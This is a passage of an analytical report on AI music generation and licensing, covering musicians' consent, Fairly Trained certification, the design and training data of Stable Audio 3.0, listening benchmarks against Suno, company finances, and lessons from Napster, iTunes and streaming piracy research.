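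In research for the BPI, the British record industry's trade body, WPI Economics found that only 16% of independent label members had begun exploring AI licensing (cited in Wieduwilt, 2026, *Nearly 300 AI licensing deals are signed*). The figure covers labels, so it doesn't show how many musicians would agree to license their work.

### The replies

The IFPI, which represents record companies internationally, responded to the open letter by telling Music Week that its members had sued infringers and developed licences to ensure that artists and songwriters "are compensated". Complete Music Update noted that this addresses the industry's dispute with AI companies but not the one between labels and musicians. The IFPI's point is still fair, because musicians can only receive a share of licence fees if AI companies pay those fees.

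Stability AI can also reply that musicians are helping to build its tools, as its agreements with Universal and Warner promised. Their involvement could make the tools more useful, and a musician who tests one could object to a feature before its public release. But advising on a tool doesn't give a musician control over the training data, and the artists a major label chooses to consult may have little in common with a session violinist.

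The company also makes tools for people who already make music, so it can argue that it isn't replacing them. Kyncl goes further and says AI "amplifies the importance of artists" because people look for names they trust when there is too much to listen to. Red also seems fairly relaxed, and said she didn't know any good songwriter who was afraid of losing work to AI.

This argument is fairly convincing for stars and for the people who operate the tools, but less so for the people they used to hire. If Moss generates the strings for his next record, he still sings on it and Redwing still sells it, but a string section loses a day's work. A professional tool may even threaten session players more than Suno does, because it is aimed at the people who hire them.

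### What certification can check

McEvoy (2026) observes in *Guilt-free AI?* that ethics and responsibility have become buzzwords among AI music companies, including Suno. Certification is meant to give customers better evidence than a company's own press release. Newton-Rex founded the best-known scheme, the non-profit Fairly Trained, in January 2024, two months after he left Stability AI.

Fairly Trained certifies models whose developers do not rely on fair use. The developer must show that it owns the training data, has a suitable licence for it or took it from the public domain. It must also have a process for checking its suppliers' rights and keep records of the data it used. A film studio would therefore know from a music model's certificate that someone outside the company had examined where the data came from, but the certificate wouldn't cover the company's image models.

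The check depends heavily on what the developer discloses, because nobody can extract a complete list of recordings from a finished model's weights. It also tests for permission from the rights holder, who may not be the musician. As Making a Scene puts it, a licence "simply means somebody received permission from somebody under a contract". Moss's recording could pass the check whether Redwing had paid him $5,000 or nothing, and whether or not it had told him.

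## Whether licensed music services can beat unlicensed ones

Most people choose a music tool because it works well, as Stability AI has accepted, although a certificate may reassure a film studio. Stability AI's models make good instrumental music but can't generate vocals, so they don't compete directly with Suno's. Suno has replaced its old models with ones it calls licensed, and listeners in a large blind comparison prefer the newest of them to every other song generator tested.

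### How Stable Audio 3.0 works

A three-minute stereo track at CD quality contains almost 16 million numbers, each giving the strength of the signal at one instant. A model would struggle to arrange so many at once. Stable Audio 3.0 therefore works on a much shorter version of the sound, as Evans, Parker and colleagues explain in *Stable Audio 3* (2026). (This Parker is Julian, one of the developers, not Sean.)

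A separate network called an autoencoder does the shortening. Its encoder turns every 4,096 instants of stereo sound, about a tenth of a second, into 256 numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers back into sound. The three-minute track shrinks to about half a million numbers, 1/32 as many as in the original.

When somebody asks for a slow piano waltz, the system goes through these steps:

1. A text encoder turns the request into numbers.
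2. The program generates random noise in the shortened form, enough for the length the user wants.
3. The diffusion model uses the text to estimate what clean music could lie under the noise.
4. The program adds fresh noise to that estimate, but less than before, and the model estimates again. It does this for eight rounds.
5. The decoder turns the last estimate into sound.

In training, the developers took each number *x* in a shortened recording, drew a random number *n* and mixed the two:

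*m* = (1 − *t*)*x* + *tn*

Here *t* is the share of noise, between 0 and 1. The model receives the mixed numbers and predicts the difference *d* = *n* − *x*. Subtracting *td* from *m* gives *x*. If *x* is 0.8, *n* is −0.4 and *t* is 0.25, then *m* is 0.5. A perfect model would predict −1.2, and 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8, the original number. Real predictions are less accurate, especially when the input is nearly all noise, so the system needs several rounds.

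At this stage the model needed fifty steps, and two more stages of training reduced that to eight. In the first, the model learned to reach in one step the result that a fixed copy of itself reached in fifteen. In the second, another network compared the model's output with real recordings that had the same descriptions, and the developers adjusted the model to make its output harder to tell apart from those recordings.

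| Model | Adjustable weights | Longest track | Time to make it on a data-centre chip | Open to download? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Music | 459 million | 2 minutes | 0.44 seconds | Yes |
| Small SFX (sound effects) | 459 million | 2 minutes | 0.44 seconds | Yes |
| Medium | 1.4 billion | 6 minutes 20 seconds | 1.31 seconds | Yes |
| Large | 2.7 billion | 6 minutes 20 seconds | 1.80 seconds | No |

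A musician can also use the models to replace selected bars of a recording, with the music on either side as a guide, or to continue an unfinished piece. In the developers' tests, continuations drifted further from the original than replacements did, because the model had music on only one side to follow.

None of the models makes vocals or lyrics, which Dubspot's *Stable Audio 3 Is Stability AI's Most Useful Audio Release Yet* calls the release's one big caveat. The developers advise users to start each music prompt with a label that marks it as instrumental.

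### The training data

Evans and colleagues list two sources of training data, neither of them a major record company. AudioSparx, the production music library that Ed Newton-Rex's team had used for the first Stable Audio, supplied 806,284 files of music, single instruments and sound effects. Freesound, a sound-sharing website, supplied another 472,618, for a total of about 1.28 million. The final version of Small Music trained only on AudioSparx files in its later stages.

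People sometimes upload music they don't own to Freesound, so the developers used software to flag any file that seemed to contain at least thirty seconds of music. They sent the flagged files to a company that detects copyrighted material and removed the ones it identified. More than half of the remaining files carry a licence that waives all conditions, and most of the others only require credit.

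According to its developers, Stable Audio 3.0 was not trained on the major labels' recordings. If the labels did license their catalogues, as 24matins reported, the recordings must be for later models. The labels' investment has so far brought Stability AI money and contacts, but not better training data.

Suno's older models trained on tens of millions of recordings, so Stability AI had perhaps a fifteenth as many files or fewer. The small catalogue seems to have had at least one audible effect. When users ask for tracks of more than six minutes, the models often produce ambient or classical music instead of the requested style, because most of the long tracks in their training data were in those genres. Medium's score for matching the request, where 1 is perfect, falls from 0.39 at two minutes to 0.28 at full length. The majors' catalogues might not help much with this fault, since most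 pop songs last three or four minutes.

### Open weights and studio tools

Three of the four models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Medium needs about 6.5 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have. Small can make a two-minute track in six seconds on a MacBook's main processor. Users own what they make and may sell it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks*.

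Stability AI gives up a lot of control in return. It can't block a request on somebody else's computer or take back a downloaded copy. It has also published the software for training the models further. A fan could train Medium on Dale Moss's recordings until it imitated his band, whether or not Redwing Records had agreed, and the result would no longer be a licensed model. The terms of the download may forbid this, but Stability AI could enforce them only if it found out.

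Suno runs its models on its own servers, which makes enforcement easier. It blocks requests that name a known artist or song, as Axios reported in *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), and screens the audio and lyrics that users upload. These controls give the major labels a reason to be more comfortable with Suno than with open weights. They might still be more comfortable with Stability AI's open weights because its models don't contain the labels' music.

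Large is available only through Stability AI's online service, a partner company or a paid business licence. The Decoder reports that business customers also get legal indemnification, a promise to cover their costs if a copyright owner sues them over the model. This helps make the product better for a film studio or games publisher, but matters much less to somebody making a birthday song. Suno would find it expensive to offer the same protection while it is fighting several lawsuits.

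Professional musicians mostly work in a digital audio workstation, the program they use to record, arrange and mix. Stability AI has made a plugin that puts Stable Audio 3.0 inside that program, so a producer can generate a drum part next to the tracks it has to fit. The company is also testing new editing software on its Stable Audio website and invites people on its homepage to try the beta.

It plans to let musicians guide the models by humming or beatboxing as well. This could be an improvement, because a drummer can tap out in two seconds a rhythm that would take a paragraph to describe. The models released in May don't follow a hummed melody or a beatboxed rhythm from moment to moment. Evans and colleagues left out such controls but say developers can add them with further training.

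According to Cheng, Akkaraju predicted in September 2026 that within a year the company's tools would be essential to making all music. That seems very unlikely because the tools can't produce a voice, although many producers would only want them for instrumental parts.

### Listening tests

In the developers' own test, fourteen people rated two-minute instrumentals, apparently on the usual scale of 1 to 5. Stable Audio 3.0 Medium averaged 4.2 for quality and 4.15 for musicality. ACE-Step 1.5, the better of the two outside models, averaged 3.35 and 3.15. The test was small and compared Stable Audio 3.0 only with older Stable Audio models and downloadable rivals, not with Suno.

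There is little independent evidence on Stable Audio 3.0. *TTM-Bench* (2026) used software to score how well music from various systems matched the musical content of the request. Stable Audio 3.0 scored about the same as Google's Lyria 3, and both were close to the older Stable Audio 2.5. These scores are respectable, but they don't show whether the music is interesting to listen to.

The best direct comparison between Suno and Stability AI is *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), in which about 2,500 people made 15,000 comparisons between pairs of tracks. Suno v3.5 scored 1.18 and Stable Audio 2 scored 0.29. By the standard formula for such scores, listeners would choose Suno about 71% of the time. Both companies have replaced those models several times since, so the result shows only that Suno was ahead then.

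More recent rankings come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its evaluators hear at least ten seconds of each of two tracks made from the same request, then pick one without knowing which model made which. In its ranking for songs with singing, *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, Suno v6 is first with 1144 points, Mureka V9.5 has 1102 and the best ElevenLabs model has 1016. If the points work like chess ratings, listeners would prefer Suno v6 to the ElevenLabs model about two times in three.

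No Stable Audio model could appear on that list, because none sings. None appeared either on a pre-v6 version of Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, where Suno V5.5 was a close second to Mureka V9. According to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the company picks models that are popular or perform well. Stable Audio's absence might reflect the company's low opinion of it or just a lack of demand, so it doesn't show how well Stable Audio would do in a test.

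Other developers have tested their own models against Suno's. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) reports that in a blind test, fifty professionals with music-making experience chose Qwen-Music over Suno V5.5 50.3% of the time, which is a tie. *YuE2* (2026) describes a test in which experts compared another model with several versions of Suno, using the best of eight songs the model generated for each request. The model came out about even with Suno v5 but lost to v6. Developers rarely publish tests that make their own product look bad, so Suno's good results here are fairly convincing.

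### Suno's move to licensed models

The result for v6 matters because Suno says the model is licensed. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026) reports that Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company trained v6 from scratch on different data from its predecessors and used nothing from Universal or Sony. If that is right, the top-ranked song generator was trained without recordings from two of the three major labels, and switching to licensed data didn't make Suno's music worse.

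Universal and Sony argue that unlicensed music reached v6 indirectly. Brody said the training data combined music licensed from partners with "user data". Suno explained that the term meant users' preferences. It makes two versions of every song, records which one the user seems to like better, and learns from the choice. But in its reply to the new lawsuit, Suno also listed its users' songs among its sources. Users made those songs with the old models, so v6 may have learned from the output of models that had trained on the majors' recordings.

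Even if v6 learned only from preferences, Suno collected many of them while running unlicensed models. Brody said what the team had learned about users' tastes mattered most. A developer that asked permission from the start would have had fewer users and learned less from them. Suno v6 is therefore good evidence that a licensed model can satisfy listeners, but weaker evidence that a company could have built one using Parker's approach.

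ElevenLabs is a better example of that route. According to Sacra's *$147M/year GarageBand for AI music production*, ElevenLabs trained only on licensed catalogues when it entered the music business in August 2025. Its models rank in the middle of the list, well below Suno's. The gap may be due as much to Suno's head start as to the training data.

### Users, revenue and funding

Suno is a much bigger music business than Stability AI by every figure available, but the figures differ in quality.

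| | Suno | Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Paying users | More than 2 million, according to Warner's chief executive | Not published |
| Yearly revenue | Outside estimate of $147 million in 2025; press reports of $200 million in late 2025 and a possible $300 million in late 2026 | Less than $20 million at the rate reported for early 2024; nothing published since |
| Latest funding round | More than $400 million, June 2026 (company figure) | $76 million, August 2026 (company figure) |
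| Valuation | $5.4 billion, June 2026 (company figure) | Not published; $1 billion in 2022 |

The $300 million comes from the Chinese financial site 中财网, in *AI音乐“寄生虫”Suno估值54亿美元 却遭唱片巨头90亿索赔* (2026). It looks plausible because it works out to $12.50 a month for each of 2 million subscribers, which is between the $8 and $24 that Sacra reports for Suno's two paid plans.

Suno's valuation rose from $2.45 billion to $5.4 billion in about seven months, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). Suno's June round alone brought in more than the $232 million Stability AI has raised since Akkaraju took over, and Stability AI has to fund images, video and games as well as music.

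Investors disagree about how long Suno's popularity will last. Amy Wu Martin, whose firm Menlo Ventures has invested in Suno, thinks Suno's real business is a new habit of making music for oneself and doesn't depend on hits (Lazarus, 2026, *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter*). Goldman (2026), in *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion*, found people using Suno for birthday songs and hospice tributes, but was less sure that such occasional uses add up to a lasting business worth billions.

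Stability AI sells mainly to professionals, who are far fewer than casual users but may each pay more, so it could succeed without coming near Suno's number of users. But Suno is pursuing the same professionals. It bought WavTool, an online audio workstation, in 2025, and Shulman (2026) says in *Introducing v6* that its staff hold weekly writing camps with artists and producers. Users of v6 can change a single line of a lyric or separate a recording into parts. Constantin observed that these are tools for people who already make music. Suno can add studio features to a popular song generator more easily than Stability AI can add singing to a studio tool, because Stability AI would need a large supply of licensed vocal recordings.

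### Licensed services after Napster

The record companies' own first licensed services, MusicNet and Pressplay, failed badly. They opened in December 2001, five months after Napster stopped file sharing. Warner, BMG and EMI owned MusicNet with the software company RealNetworks, while Universal and Sony owned Pressplay. These were the two joint services that Judge Patel let Napster investigate.

MusicNet subscribers could stream 100 songs and download another 100 for $9.95 a month. The downloads stopped working after thirty days, and subscribers couldn't copy them to a CD or a portable player. Pressplay allowed some copying to CD on its more expensive plans, but no more than two songs a month by any one artist. Neither service launched with music from all five major record groups. Napster users had been able to get nearly everything for free and keep it. In 2006, PC World put both services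 on its list of the worst technology products of all time.

Roxio, which had bought Napster's name, bought Pressplay too in 2003 and reopened it as Napster.

Apple opened the iTunes store in April 2003 with about 200,000 songs from all five major record companies, at 99 cents each. Buyers could keep the songs, copy them to CDs and play them on an iPod. They bought a million in the first week, although the store worked only on Apple computers, which few people had. The same companies had licensed MusicNet and Pressplay, but Apple's store did better than those services because Apple had persuaded the companies to accept terms that customers liked.

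Download sales still didn't make up for lost CD sales. CDs brought in $12.8 billion in the United States in 1999, and downloads never reached $3 billion a year. Revenue recovered with streaming subscriptions, once Spotify had its American licences.

The figures below are the RIAA's, at retail prices. The last column adjusts them for consumer inflation.

| Year | US recorded music revenue | In 2024 dollars | What was happening |
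|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $14.6 billion | $27 billion | Peak; Napster opens |
| 2003 | $11.9 billion | $20 billion | The iTunes store opens |
| 2008 | $8.8 billion | $13 billion | CD sales keep falling |
| 2011 | $7.1 billion | $10 billion | Spotify opens in the US |
| 2014 | About $7 billion | $9 billion | Close to the lowest point |
| 2019 | $11.1 billion | $14 billion | Subscriptions grow quickly |
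| 2021 | $15.0 billion | $17 billion | Revenue passes the 1999 figure, before inflation |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion | $18 billion | Growth slows |

Music industry revenue kept falling for more than a decade after the iTunes store opened, so a popular licensed service was not enough to stop the decline, at least when it sold songs one at a time.

### Whether file sharing caused the fall

The best-known study to find no harm is *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (2007), by the economists Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf. They matched downloads with American sales of 680 albums over seventeen weeks in late 2002. Popular albums sell well and attract many downloads, so simply comparing the two would be misleading. The economists instead looked at the effect of German school holidays, when teenagers spent more time online and offered more files. This made downloading easier for Americans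 without otherwise affecting American sales. Albums downloaded more for this reason didn't sell noticeably worse.

Stan Liebowitz, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, argued that German holidays could not plausibly have influenced American downloading so much. The method also compares weeks and albums with one another, so it could miss a slow decline in music buying overall. In *Testing File-Sharing's Impact on Music Album Sales in Cities* (2008), Liebowitz compared American cities and found that sales fell more where more people had gone online. He concluded that file sharing had caused the whole decline. But he measured internet use rather than file sharing, and people with a new internet connection also had other new ways to spend their time, which could also have reduced sales.

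Other estimates fall between these two. Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel's *Piracy on the High C's* (2006) surveyed American college students and found that each album they downloaded reduced their purchases by about a fifth of an album, possibly more. Most downloads were therefore of music the students would not have bought. Seung-Hyun Hong's *Measuring the Effect of Napster on Recorded Music Sales* (2013) used household spending records and attributed about 20% of the fall in sales during Napster's lifetime to file sharing, mainly in homes with children.

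Most published studies find that file sharing did some harm, and it probably caused a substantial part of the fall in music sales. But sales also fell because many people had finished replacing their old records with CDs by 2000, and because the iTunes store, a licensed service, let people buy the one song they wanted for 99 cents instead of an album for $15.

### Whether streaming reduced piracy

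In *As Streaming Reaches Flood Stage, Does It Stimulate or Depress Music Sales?* (2018), Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found that Spotify reduced both piracy and paid downloads. Every 137 streams replaced one sale. At the rates they used, that sale would have earned the industry 82 cents and the streams earned about 96 cents, so Spotify hardly changed total revenue in the early years they studied. Revenue grew much more later, when many more people subscribed.

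Survey data also supports this. The market research firm NPD found that the number of Americans using file-sharing services for music fell from 33 million in 2005 to 21 million in 2012. Nearly half of those who had stopped or cut back gave free legal streaming as their main reason. People may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they were afraid of a lawsuit, but the answer fits Parker's 2010 prediction.

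Enforcement also played a part. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang (2014), in *Piracy and Music Sales*, studied a 2009 Swedish law that made it easier to identify file sharers. After it took effect, internet traffic fell by 16% and digital music sales rose by 48%, though the effect on traffic faded within months. Brett Danaher and colleagues (2014) found that iTunes song sales in France rose by about 22%, relative to similar countries, after people learned of a law that threatened to disconnect repeat offenders. LimeWire, one of the largest file-sharing services, closed in 2010 under an American court order, nine months before Spotify launched in the United States.

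Licensed streaming beat unlicensed services while courts and legislators were making them riskier to use, but it didn't eliminate them. In a 2023 survey for the IFPI, 29% of respondents across 26 countries said they still got some music from unlicensed sources.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Napster and iTunes offered the same recordings. Once Apple had its licences, "Tuesday Ferry" sounded no worse from iTunes than from Napster, so iTunes could compete on convenience, reliability and price. But a licensed AI model makes different music from an unlicensed one, and if its training data is poorer, a convenient plugin may not make up for it. Suno v6 suggests that the disadvantage can be small, but Suno had several hundred million dollars and years of user feedback.

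Napster was free, so every licensed service had to persuade people to pay for music they could get for nothing. Suno, by contrast, charges for its best models, while anyone can download Stability AI's licensed ones. A licensed developer may therefore find it easier to compete with Suno on price than Pressplay did with Napster, provided it can afford to give its models away.

The legal timing also differs. A court had taken Napster offline before iTunes opened, but Suno will probably have run its new models for about a year before an American court rules on fair use in its case. Even if Suno is clearly defeated over its old models, it would probably lose money but not its users, unless the second lawsuit succeeds against v6.

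Listeners who switched from Napster to Spotify kept playing the same musicians, who then earned at least a little money from it. People who switch from an unlicensed song generator to a licensed one are still listening to generated songs, so Moss would benefit only if he earned more from the licence than he lost when listeners stopped playing his records.
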